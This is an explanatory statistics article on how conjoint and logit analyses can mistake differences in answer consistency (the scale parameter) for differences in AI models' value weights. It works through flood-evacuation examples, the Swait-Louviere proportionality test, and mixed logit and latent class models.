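# Separating response noise from value differences when comparing AI models' tradeoffs

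## How tradeoff weights are estimated from choices, and where noise enters

A tradeoff study gives an AI model choices between competing considerations, such as lives and money, and estimates from its answers how much each consideration counts. Researchers then compare the estimates across models to describe how their priorities differ. The statistical methods come from economics and marketing research, where analysts have long applied them to people, and they have a well-known weakness. Each estimate mixes how much a consideration matters to the chooser with how consistently the chooser answers. Estimates can therefore differ between two models with the same priorities, or be similar even when the models' priorities differ.

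Two hypothetical AI models advise on flood evacuation. Each question offers two plans, which differ in expected casualties and in cost. For both models, avoiding the high casualty figure is worth one and a half times as much as avoiding the high cost, but one model chooses steadily and the other erratically. When two plans cost the same, the steady model picks the plan with fewer casualties 95% of the time and the erratic model 65%. When casualties are equal, the steady model picks the cheaper plan 88% of the time and the erratic model 60%. A researcher who fits the usual choice model to the answers will get a casualty coefficient about five times as large for the steady model, and could easily conclude that it values human life five times as much, even though the two models differ only in how consistently they choose.

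### A small conjoint experiment

The evacuation questions form a conjoint experiment, which varies several attributes (features of the options) at once, at random or in every combination, to estimate the effect of each. The attributes here are casualties and cost, and each has two levels, say 10 or 100 deaths and $1 million or $10 million. A coin toss sets the level of each attribute in each plan, so the 10-death plans are on average no cheaper than the 100-death plans. If the 10-death plans are chosen more often, the reason is the difference in deaths, apart from chance.

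Marketing researchers took up the method in the early 1970s to measure what consumers want. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, made the case for it in political science and defined the quantity that many later studies report, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in a choice probability or rating when one attribute changes and the others vary as designed. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates who varied on eight attributes, including religion, income and military service. For a given background and opponent, the effect of income is the probability that voters choose a rich candidate minus the probability that they choose an otherwise identical poor one. The AMCE averages this difference over all combinations of backgrounds and opponents,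 weighting each combination by how often it occurs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

Hainmueller and colleagues stress that researchers can estimate the AMCE without a theory of how people decide. Random assignment identifies the average effect whether people weigh everything up or follow a rule of thumb. But the AMCE depends on the mix of other attributes in the experiment. It is also measured in percentage points of choice probability, so it shrinks when answers become more random.

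Studies of AI models often reduce the estimates to one dominant factor for each model, the attribute or value with the largest estimated effect or the highest win rate. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), for example, calls the attribute with the largest absolute coefficient a model's "primary factor". Any such label depends on the levels the experimenter chose. If the evacuation plans had cost either $1 million or $10 billion, cost might well have been the dominant factor.

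### From weights to choice probabilities

To get from priorities to percentages, analysts use random utility theory, which splits the value of an option to the chooser into two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the part the analyst can write down. In the evacuation example, it is β₁ × (high casualties) + β₂ × (high cost), where each bracket equals 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if not. The βs are preference weights, which measure how much each attribute adds to or subtracts from an option's value for the chooser. For both imaginary models, they are −3 for high casualties and −2 for high cost, in arbitrary units. The error, ε, includes everything outside V that affects the choice, and the error variance measures its spread.

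The chooser takes the option with the higher utility, errors included. Plan 1 wins if V₁ + ε₁ is greater than V₂ + ε₂, which is the same as saying that ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than V₁ − V₂. The analyst cannot see the errors and has to assume a distribution for them. The logit model, the standard choice, assumes that each error is an independent draw from the extreme value type I distribution, a somewhat lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, and this gives the choice probability a simple form:

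P(plan 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(V₁ − V₂)))

Here α is the scale parameter. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter in TFResource's transport-modelling reference, gives the error variance as π²/(6α²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28/α and shrinks as α grows. As α approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely to be chosen regardless of its value, and as α grows without limit, the chooser always takes the better option.

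If the steady model has a scale of 1 and the erratic model has a scale of 0.2, their errors have standard deviations of about 1.3 and 6.4, compared with a casualty weight of 3. If each model then chooses between a plan with few casualties and a high cost and a plan with many casualties and a low cost, V is higher for the first plan by −2 − (−3) = 1. The steady model picks the first plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and the erratic model picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%.

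| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference weights (casualties, cost) | −3, −2 | −3, −2 |
| Scale parameter | 1 | 0.2 |
| Coefficients a logit analysis would return | −3, −2 | −0.6, −0.4 |
| AMCE of low rather than high casualties | 40.7 points | 14.3 points |
| AMCE of low rather than high cost | 25.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Casualty coefficient divided by cost coefficient | 1.5 | 1.5 |

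### Why only the product can be estimated

In the formula, α multiplies every weight. Doubling all the weights and halving α leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two cases. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the analyst estimates the product θ = αβ, never α or β alone. This is because utility has no natural unit. A casualty weight of 3 can be judged large or small only relative to another weight or to the size of the error. Software therefore sets α to 1, which in effect measures every weight in units of that chooser's own noise. The scale parameter still exists even though it cannot be identified, according to *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory.

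Within one data set the convention causes no problems, because every coefficient is multiplied by the same α. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels α (αβ₁/αβ₂ = β₁/β₂) and leaves the relative weight, the ratio of two preference weights within one model. This ratio is 1.5 for both imaginary models. Comparing coefficients across models does cause problems, because α can differ between them. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe the same situation among people, with two groups of respondents who have the same underlying preferences but different error variances.

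Noise also affects the AMCE, even though the AMCE doesn't rely on a theory of choice. In the table, the casualty effect is almost three times as large for the steady model as for the erratic one, although both give casualties the same weight. Even the ratio of the two AMCEs differs slightly, at 1.51 for the erratic model and 1.59 for the steady one, because probabilities flatten out as they near 0 or 100%.

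Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so with unlimited data both models would be assigned the same dominant factor, but with limited data they may not be. If the researcher asks each model about 200 randomly drawn pairs and ranks the AMCEs, cost will rank first by chance for the erratic model in roughly one such study in four. For the steady model, the chance is between 1% and 2%.

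Comparing coefficients can also hide real differences. Suppose a third model has a scale of 1 and weights of −0.6 for casualties and −1.2 for cost. Its casualty coefficient equals the erratic model's, so a researcher who compared only that number would conclude that the two models value lives equally. But the third model tends to favor saving money over saving lives, and the erratic model does not.

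The algebra was in textbooks by the 1980s, but applied researchers often ignored it. Swait and Louviere pointed out in 1993 that marketing researchers were comparing coefficients across data sets as if the scale were equal in all of them, and proposed first checking whether two sets of coefficients are proportional. A later marketing paper, *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, describes how a firm might conclude that one market is more sensitive to price than another when customers there are merely more decisive, and then adopt the wrong strategy.

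The paper also shows how much error arises when taste plays almost no part. One person looked at two coloured boxes on a screen thousands of times and tried to click the redder one. In the first experiment, the choice was wrong about 9% of the time. In the second, which used colours that the person easily confused, it was wrong half the time. The person also chose one of the boxes about 60% of the time, though each was redder equally often. Left-eye dominance or an easier mouse movement may explain this bias.

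### What counts as noise in a language model

A language model's answers vary for different reasons than a person's, the most familiar being sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's internal scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so for a one-token answer, halving the temperature has exactly the same effect as doubling α in the logit formula.

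Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software take the most probable token every time, but Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that this hides the uncertainty without removing it. If sampling were their only source of error, both imaginary models would choose lives over money every time at temperature 0, and the erratic model's 55% preference for lives would look absolute. Some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to server load. The number of requests that a machine handles together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. The effect is usually small. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated temperature-0 runs of the same question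 differed in whether the answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

The effects of wording and order are harder to average out, because repeating a question leaves them unchanged. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models, using 30 wordings of the instructions and, separately, ten random seeds for one fixed wording. For 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, the combined variation from seeds and wordings exceeded the spread between models. That count is probably too high, because they added the two standard deviations, which overstates the total if the two sources are independent. Wording matters less on some tasks. In Messing's breakdown of a multiple-choice knowledge test, it accounted for under 3% of the variance in the average score.

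Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, then swapped the order of the two. The swap changed the ranking of moral principles, or the way the answers failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the researchers read the probabilities of the first token directly. Whether an order effect counts as noise depends on the design. If the experimenter shuffles the order and leaves it out of the equation, the effect goes into the error and lowers α. If the option that saves lives always comes first, the same effect inflates the casualty weight.

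The remaining source of noise is everything the analyst left out of the equation. *Logit Model*, a set of econometrics slides, defines the error as "utility from unobserved attributes", which the analyst treats as random. Suppose some evacuation plans would close a hospital, and one AI model always avoids them. An analyst whose equation includes only casualties and cost will see that model sometimes choose a plan with more casualties and a higher cost for no apparent reason, and will estimate a low scale (α) for it. Yet the model may be perfectly consistent and give the same answers if the experiment were repeated. A low α means that the analyst's equation predicts the choices badly, and inconsistency in the model's responses is only one possible cause.

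### Why the distinction matters for audits

Messing notes that evaluations of this sort inform decisions about which models to deploy and what safety standards to set, and Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, medicine and national security among the fields where language models already serve as decision aids. Reporting that one model gives less weight to human life than another is a serious charge, and the right response depends on whether it is true. If the gap is sampling noise, the operator can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With 25 independent repeats, the erratic model would choose the plan with fewer casualties at equal cost more than 90% of the time, up from 65% with a single answer. However, majority voting doesn't correct a bias caused by the wording, and if the weights themselves differ, it makes matters worse because the model acts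 on the wrong priorities more reliably.

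## What theory says can be told apart

Noise distorts some comparisons between AI models but not others. As the evacuation example showed, the scale parameter α does not change the ratios or order of the logit coefficients within one AI model.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, uses a transport example to separate a scale effect from a difference in priorities. Travellers choose among trips that differ in time, cost and number of changes, and the analyst lets income influence the choice. If a higher income multiplies all three coefficients by the same number, that number cancels when one coefficient is divided by another, so rich and poor travellers put the same money value on an hour saved. If income affects only the cost coefficient, every money value depends on income. Likewise, erratic answering shrinks all the coefficients estimated for an AI model in proportion,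 while indifference to cost shrinks only the cost coefficient.

If one AI model gives the most weight to casualties and another to cost, a difference in α cannot fully explain the disagreement, provided that the data are unlimited, the logit formula describes the choices and the attribute levels match. Real studies only partly meet these conditions. A larger sample reduces the risk that chance alone produces the wrong dominant factor, but it does not correct saturation or response bias.

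### Saturation

Probabilities cannot go above 100%, so an attribute that almost settles the answer leaves little room for the others. Suppose an AI model accepts or rejects proposals that have two attributes, x₁ and x₂, each either favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1), with equal chances. The first attribute has twice the weight of the second:

P(accept) = F(α(2x₁ + x₂)), where F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

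The AMCE of x₁ is the average gain in acceptance when x₁ changes from −1 to +1. If x₂ is favourable, the gain is F(3α) − F(−α), and if x₂ is unfavourable, it is F(α) − F(−3α). Because F(−z) = 1 − F(z), both gains equal F(3α) + F(α) − 1. By the same steps, the AMCE of x₂ is F(3α) − F(α).

| Scale α | Logit coefficients | AMCE of x₁ | AMCE of x₂ | Ratio of AMCEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 24.1 points | 11.7 points | 2.1 |
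| 1 | 2 and 1 | 68.4 points | 22.2 points | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 87.8 points | 11.7 points | 7.5 |

The weights are 2 to 1 in every row, and the logit coefficients keep that ratio, but the AMCEs do not. At a scale of 2, a favourable first attribute leads to acceptance 88% of the time even when the second is unfavourable, so a favourable second attribute can add only 12 points. As consistency increases, the second attribute's AMCE rises to about 23 points near α = 0.8 and then falls towards zero, which is why it is the same in the first and last rows. Comparing those two AI models on the second attribute alone would show no difference.

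*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports AMCEs but cautions that differences between them "are not marginal rates of substitution", the rates at which a chooser would give up one thing for another. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which evaluates whether AI agents can replace human participants in conjoint experiments, treats the AMCE as the key quantity. But if AI agents answer more consistently than people, their AMCEs will differ from the human ones even when both give the attributes the same relative weights.

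The order of the two effects does survive in this design. Subtracting the second AMCE from the first leaves 2F(α) − 1, which is positive whenever α is. The result also holds more generally. Take any two attributes with weights β₁ > β₂ > 0, and let c stand for whatever else contributes to the value of the proposal. Cases in which both attributes are favourable, or both unfavourable, contribute equally to the two AMCEs and drop out of the subtraction. The mixed cases remain:

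AMCE₁ − AMCE₂ = F(α(β₁ − β₂ + c)) − F(α(β₂ − β₁ + c))

F always increases and the first bracket is larger, so the difference is positive for every c and therefore on average. The proof requires that each of the two attributes is favourable half the time, independently of the other and of c. In a paired question, the rival option is part of c, so the proof covers the evacuation experiment.

Without that balance, the order can reverse. Suppose the AI model leans towards acceptance, so that the value of a proposal is 2x₁ + x₂ + 2, and the experimenter makes x₂ favourable in 90% of proposals. At a scale of 0.25, the AMCEs are 21.8 points for x₁ and 11.1 for x₂. At a scale of 2, they are 19.5 and 38.2. The larger effect switches from x₁ to x₂ even though the weights are the same and there is no sampling error. This happens because the more consistent model usually accepts a proposal unless both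 attributes are unfavourable. The first attribute therefore changes the answer mainly when the second is unfavourable, in 10% of proposals, while the second changes it mainly when the first is unfavourable, in half of them.

A conditional AMCE, which holds some of the other attributes fixed, would expose the problem. For the consistent model, the effect of x₁ is 88 points when x₂ is unfavourable and 12 when it is favourable. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) similarly notes that a narrow confidence interval around an AMCE of zero implies only that the marginal effect is weak, since averaging can hide larger effects in particular combinations of attributes.

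Fitting a logit model avoids saturation if the formula is right, but the same paper lists misspecification as one of the method's main difficulties. For example, suppose the AI model with a scale of 2 in the table also has a lapse rate of 10%, meaning it answers one question in ten at random, whatever the options are worth. All its AMCEs shrink by a tenth, so their ratio stays at 7.5. But the logit formula has no term for lapses, so the fitted coefficients become 2.29 and 0.61, which are still in the correct order but have a ratio of 3.75 instead of 2. A change in scale therefore doesn't affect the ratio of logit coefficients, but other kinds of randomness can.

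### Response bias

A bias towards one answer position does not change the ranking if position is unrelated to content. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* lists the absence of profile-order effects among the assumptions that let researchers estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) from a simple difference in average choices. Language models often violate this assumption. If the order follows an attribute instead of being randomized, the resulting error depends on the scale.

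Suppose both evacuation models choose the first-listed plan 60% of the time when the two plans are equally good. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* recorded about the same bias in its one human subject. The bias adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the first plan. If the questionnaire always lists the cheaper plan first, the estimated cost coefficient grows in size by about 0.4. For the steady model, it rises from 2 to about 2.4, still less than the 3 for casualties, but for the erratic model it rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, more than the 0.6 for casualties. The researcher would then report that one AI model prioritizes lives and the other prioritizes money, and collecting more answers would only make this conclusion look more certain.

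### The Swait–Louviere test

The standard test for separating scale from weights, proposed by Swait and Louviere in 1993, checks whether two sets of coefficients are proportional. It uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted statistical model assigns to the answers actually given. The log-likelihood is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. For two AI models that answered questions with the same attributes, the test has the following steps.

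1. Fit the logit model to each AI model's answers alone and add the two log-likelihoods, L₁ + L₂.
2. Pool the answers and fit a single set of weights, letting one free number, the relative scale, multiply all the weights for the second AI model. Analysts often find it by trying many values and keeping the one that fits best. Call the log-likelihood L_pooled.
3. Compute −2 × [L_pooled − (L₁ + L₂)]. If the weights are proportional, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. A value too large for that distribution means that one set of relative weights cannot describe both AI models, and the test ends there.
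4. If step 3 finds no such conflict, refit the pooled data with the relative scale fixed at 1. Twice the loss in log-likelihood, compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, tests whether the two scales are equal.

The degrees of freedom in step 3 equal the number of free parameters that pooling removes. With two data sets and K weights, the separate fits have 2K parameters and the pooled fit has K + 1 (the weights and the relative scale), which leaves K − 1 degrees of freedom. With G data sets, there are (G − 1)(K − 1). Some applied papers use K + 1 for two data sets, which counts the relative scale as a restriction instead of a free parameter. This error makes different weights look equal too often. With five weights, a statistic of 8 exceeds the 10% critical value for four degrees of freedom (7.78) but not the one for six (10.64). With only one weight, K − 1 is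 zero and there is nothing to test, because a single coefficient gives no information about priorities separate from scale.

Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, compared how residents around Kobe and Yokohama chose between apartments that differed in price, air pollution and other attributes. Fitted separately, the log-likelihoods were −307.37 for Kobe and −1002.04 for Yokohama, or −1309.41 together. The pooled fit with a free relative scale reached −1367.88. Twice the difference is 116.94, and the test rejected a common set of weights. Yet the two cities did not differ significantly when Ohdoko compared only the price that residents would pay for cleaner air, which is one ratio of weights. These results are compatible because two groups can agree on one ratio and disagree on others, and the estimate of a single ratio may also be too imprecise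 to reveal a difference.

The test for weights should come before the test for scale, because a relative scale has no clear meaning unless the weights are proportional. If they are not, the best-fitting scale is a compromise among attributes that need different multipliers. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared choices from South Africa and Zimbabwe. The first stage showed different preferences in the two countries (χ² = 44.47), so the study could not test for scale and modelled each location separately.

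Other comparisons have found no significant difference in the weights. In *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between a private car, taxis, public transport and vehicle sharing, using four question formats. In some, the name of each option was a heading, and in others it was one attribute among several. The format did not significantly affect the estimated coefficients, although the estimated amounts people would pay for improvements were slightly higher when the names were headings. They also describe an earlier study of environmental policy options, with and without policy names, in which the weights did not differ significantly once the analysis allowed for scale. Analysts can also apply the test within a single questionnaire. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including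 duration to value health states* splits the questions into early, middle and late batches and interprets a falling scale as fatigue.

Nobody knows the true weights in these studies, so *Taste or Scale?* (2026) uses simulated choosers instead. It simulates 500 cancer patients and 500 caregivers with the same weights but different scales, each making three choices between treatments. The test was correct at both stages, as it did not reject equal weights (7.87) and firmly rejected equal scales (134.1). However, a single simulated data set cannot show how often the test goes wrong. The study also compared money values between the groups with 40,000 simulated draws and found no significant difference. That check deserves some caution because Hess advises against simulation-based intervals for the standard errors of ratios, since the result depends on how the analyst wrote the formula.

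Limited data are a bigger problem for the test than its formula. In the evacuation example, the erratic model gives casualties 1.5 times the weight of cost, and the third model gives them half the weight of cost. A large-sample calculation suggests that with 200 random pairs for each model, step 3 would detect this threefold difference in relative weight only a little more than a third of the time at the 5% level. Raising that to 80% would take about 600 pairs for each model. But 200 pairs would almost always reveal the fivefold difference in scale between the steady and erratic models. Researchers with small samples are therefore prone to conclude that two AI models differ only in noise, even when their relative weights also differ.

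A non-significant result in step 3 is therefore weak evidence of shared priorities. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* handles a similar problem with an equivalence test. It defines a change of up to 5 percentage points in an attribute's effect as negligible before the test is run, and accepts "no difference" only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls within that bound. A comparison of AI models could do the same with relative weights, for instance by requiring the interval for the ratio between two models' relative weights to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

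### Caring more or erring less

Even with unlimited data, the test cannot distinguish an AI model that puts more weight on everything from one whose responses are less noisy. Tutz and Mauerer (2020), in *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models*, build a voting model in which the size of the error depends on the voter's characteristics, such as age. They describe the term for this effect both as an error variance and as the distinctness of a voter's preferences. If the estimated error were smaller for older voters, the data could not show whether they felt more strongly about the issues or just made fewer mistakes.

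Analysts can instead fix one weight rather than the error. Setting the cost weight to −1, for example, lets software estimate a scale for each AI model. But this assumes that all the models care equally about cost, and the scale estimates depend on that assumption. Fixing the cost weight makes the third evacuation model appear three times as consistent as the erratic one (1.2 against 0.4), while fixing the casualty weight makes the two appear equally consistent (0.6 each). Their true scales in the example are 1 and 0.2, so neither choice recovers the fivefold difference. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, demonstrates the same dependence in data from two real choice experiments and gives examples of published papers that overlooked it.

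More elaborate choice models, such as the one in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, let the scale vary at random across a population, but they also need such a convention. Information from outside the choices can help. For instance, an experimenter who changes an AI model's sampling temperature knows that this changes the noise but not the weights.

### Ratings instead of choices

Some studies ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and analyse the ratings with ordinary linear regression. Random errors in a rating then average out. They make the coefficients less precise without shrinking them, so an erratic AI model no longer appears to care less. The coefficients now depend on how much of the scale the AI model uses. A simple way to write this is

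rating = a + b × (V + ε)

where a is the AI model's general generosity and b is the number of rating points it gives per unit of value. If two AI models have the same weights of 3 for casualties and 2 for cost, and one spreads its ratings from 0 to 100 while the other stays between 40 and 60, the estimated effects are 60 and 40 points for the first and 12 and 8 for the second. Again the ratio is right and the sizes mislead.

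Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of the leftover error cancels b but does not separate the weights from the noise. It leaves each weight divided by the spread of the noise, which is the same product of weight and scale that choice data give. Saturation also returns if ratings bunch up near the ends of the range. An AI model that already gives 95 to any plan with few casualties can add only 5 points for a low cost.

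The regression also assumes that a step of 10 points means the same amount of value everywhere on the scale. This assumption was common in agricultural economics, where 17 of 23 conjoint studies between 1990 and 2001 used interval rating scales. *Analysis of Cardinal and Ordinal Assumptions in Conjoint Analysis*, by Harrison, Gillespie and Fields, tested the assumption and found it false. It compared a model that uses only the order of the ratings (ordered probit) with one that takes the numbers at face value but allows for ratings piling up at both ends of the scale (two-limit tobit). The two models' estimates of underlying utility did not differ, so the false assumption did little harm in that data. The order-only model is a problem for comparisons across choosers because it fixes the size of the error, which again confounds response noise with value differences.

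Comparing ratings and choices from the same AI model is still useful. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, by Hensher, Louviere and Swait, treats random utility theory as common ground for comparing ways of eliciting preferences. On that view, the relative weights should agree across the two formats even if their absolute sizes differ, and a disagreement in the relative weights suggests that at least one format is distorting the answers.

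### Noise that differs between questions

So far we have assumed that each AI model has one scale, α. If some comparisons are harder than others, α varies from question to question. If it varies with an attribute, it no longer cancels.

Suppose the evacuation questionnaire gives each cost as a single figure but spreads the casualty forecast over a long table. An AI model with weights of 3 for casualties and 2 for cost might then have a scale of 1 when only the costs differ and 0.4 when the casualties differ. It would pick the cheaper of two otherwise equal plans 88% of the time, but the plan with fewer casualties only 77% of the time. Over the full set of random pairs, cost would have a slightly higher AMCE than casualties (26.1 points against 25.4), even though the model gives casualties more weight. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from assuming a single scale.

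Very easy questions also cause trouble. When one option is better on every attribute, respondents almost always choose it. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data* finds that such questions affect the scale and may therefore bias the estimated weights, and it proposes a way to detect them in advance.

Questions that set the two attributes directly against each other are more robust. In the example, a plan with few casualties and a high cost is worth more than one with many casualties and a low cost. If the errors are symmetric and the order of the options is balanced, the AI model will choose the first plan more than half the time at any scale above zero (60% at a scale of 0.4). The percentage is a poor measure of how much more casualties matter, but it correctly ranks the two attributes for these particular levels, which the AMCEs did not.

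Uneven difficulty also shows up in pairwise choices among three options. Suppose the AI model compares plans A (few casualties, low cost), B (few casualties, high cost) and C (many casualties, low cost). It chooses A over B 88% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 77% of the time. If choice probabilities depended only on where the options stand on one scale of value, it would choose A over C at least 88% of the time, because the gap in value between A and C would be the widest of the three. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, calls this single-scale property Simple Scalability. Two weaker models, Moderate Utility and Weak Utility, allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others.

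Pooling choosers with different preferences can produce a similar pattern. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. This could mean that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but the same percentages would arise if nobody found any comparison hard and 58% of people ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39% ranked fruit snacks first, and 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last. In both experiments that Si examined, differences between people were enough to explain the pattern.

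Some choice patterns can distinguish between the explanations. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, but A beats C only 60% of the time, no mixture of choosers who each satisfy Simple Scalability could produce this pattern, so at least some comparisons must be harder than others. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, three equal groups with different fixed rankings would produce the cycle, but a single chooser with stable values would not, however hard the comparisons.

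Researchers can rarely ask one person about every pair often enough to measure these probabilities, but they can ask a language model each question many times or read its answer probabilities directly. Averaging over personas or system prompts removes this advantage, because a model whose priorities change with its instructions is then statistically equivalent to a group of people with different priorities.

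## Statistical models that let weights and noise vary, and their record on human choices

The Swait–Louviere test needs enough answers from each chooser, or each group, to estimate its weights separately. Surveys rarely collect that many from one person, so analysts pool everyone's answers, assume that the weights follow some distribution across people, and estimate that distribution. Several models of this kind also let the noise vary, and some of their users have claimed that the models separate noise from weights.

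### Mixed logit and its restricted forms

Mixed logit gives each chooser a personal set of coefficients, θ, which stays the same for all of that chooser's answers. The analyst does not know the set, so the probability of a chooser's whole series of T answers is an average over all possible sets:

P = ∫ [P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × … × P_T(θ)] f(θ) dθ

Here P₁(θ) is the ordinary logit probability of the answer given to question 1, and so on for the other questions. The function f(θ) describes how common each set of coefficients is. The analyst chooses the shape of f, usually a normal distribution, and the software estimates its mean and spread. Each coefficient is the product of the scale α and a preference weight β. The models below differ in how they let this product vary from one chooser, n, to the next.

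| Model | Coefficients of chooser n | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled logit | αₙβ | All choosers have the same relative weights |
| Mixed logit, uncorrelated | β + ηₙ, with independent deviations ηₙ | One coefficient gives no information about another |
| Mixed logit, fully correlated | β + ηₙ, with any correlations | Only the shape of f |
| Generalized multinomial logit (G-MNL) | αₙβ + [γ + (1 − γ)αₙ]ηₙ | In its usual form, scale is the only source of correlation |
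| Latent class logit | θ_q for class q | A few types of chooser exist |
| Scale-adjusted latent class | α_sβ_q for class q and scale group s | Within a class, choosers differ only in scale |

Scaled logit multiplies all the average weights, β, by a single number, αₙ, for each chooser n. This number usually follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, so no chooser can like an attribute that another dislikes. G-MNL adds each chooser's own deviations, ηₙ, from the average weights. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much those deviations grow with αₙ. Many applications set γ to 0, which makes the chooser's weights αₙ(β + ηₙ).

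A difference in scale makes all of a chooser's coefficients larger or smaller together, so the coefficients are correlated across choosers. Uncorrelated mixed logit cannot represent this correlation and treats the differences in scale as variation in relative weights. Suppose every chooser in the evacuation experiment gives casualties 1.5 times the weight of cost, and only the scales differ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log α. A model with independent lognormal coefficients that matched the spread of each coefficient would imply that 28% of choosers weight cost above casualties, although none do.

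Full correlation removes this error but adds many parameters. With ten attributes there are 45 correlations to estimate, compared with one scale parameter in the usual G-MNL. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) points out that G-MNL's name is misleading, because the model generalizes ordinary logit but is restricted compared with a fully correlated mixed logit.

Analysts can also estimate these models in willingness-to-pay space, which expresses every weight in units of cost. The value of an evacuation plan becomes

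V = −c × (high cost + w × high casualties)

where c is the size of the cost coefficient and w is the relative weight of casualties, 1.5 in the example. Hess compares this to measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes, which changes the numbers but not the model. With latent classes the two versions are also identical. With continuous distributions they are the same model only if they imply the same distribution of coefficients, and an assumption of independence means something different in each. Independent coefficients in the ordinary version rule out differences in scale. Independence between c and w allows them, because c multiplies everything.

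In willingness-to-pay space, c depends on both the scale and the chooser's concern about cost. Some researchers are therefore wrong to conclude that this space is free of scale, and others are wrong to call c "the scale parameter".

### Classes of choosers

Latent class logit replaces the continuous distribution with a small number of classes. The probability of a chooser's answers is the average of the answers' probabilities under each class, weighted by the class's share of the population. Marketing researchers like the method because they can name each class, but differences in noise can produce separate classes that have the same tastes.

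Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt illustrate this in *Removing the Scale Factor Confound in Multinomial Logit Choice Models* (2008), a paper in the conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint software. They imagine two groups of customers who give three brands the same weights but differ in scale by a factor of two. An ordinary latent class analysis would tend to split them into two segments, one appearing to have preferences twice as strong as the other's.

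Their scale-adjusted latent class model sorts choosers by both weights and scale. They fix the scale of one group at 1 and estimate the others relative to it. In data on coffee makers from 185 respondents, the best ordinary model and the best scale-adjusted model both had five classes, but 37% of the respondents changed class when the model allowed for differences in scale. The more consistent group, about half the sample, had an estimated scale 11 times that of the other group.

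In their second example, allowing for scale reversed a conclusion. 176 people made 18 choices between televisions, and an ordinary latent class model found three classes with preferences and a fourth that answered at random. The estimated difference in value between the lowest and highest prices was 1.72 in class 1, 1.54 in class 2 and 0.73 in class 3, so class 3 seemed to care least about price. But classes 1 and 2 consisted mostly of consistent choosers, with a scale of 3.7, while class 3 consisted mostly of choosers with a scale of 1. Dividing the first two figures by 3.7, as a rough correction, gives 0.46 and 0.42, which makes class 3 appear the most sensitive to price. The class of random answerers also shrank, because most of its members fit class 1 or 2 with a low scale.

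Completion times support this account. They ranged from 1 to 22 minutes, and in the scale-adjusted model they predicted a respondent's scale group but not their taste class. People who rush through a survey plausibly make more errors.

The reversal still depends on the assumption that the same two scales, 1 and 3.7, apply to every class, which the choice data cannot test. The data can show that some members of class 1 are 3.7 times as consistent as others, but not that the erratic members of class 1 are exactly as erratic as those of class 3. The model would fit exactly as well if everyone in class 3 were twice as consistent as the corresponding people in the other classes. On the rough figures above, class 3's price effect would then fall to about 0.37, making class 3 the least price-sensitive again. Comparing price with screen size within each class would have avoided the problem.

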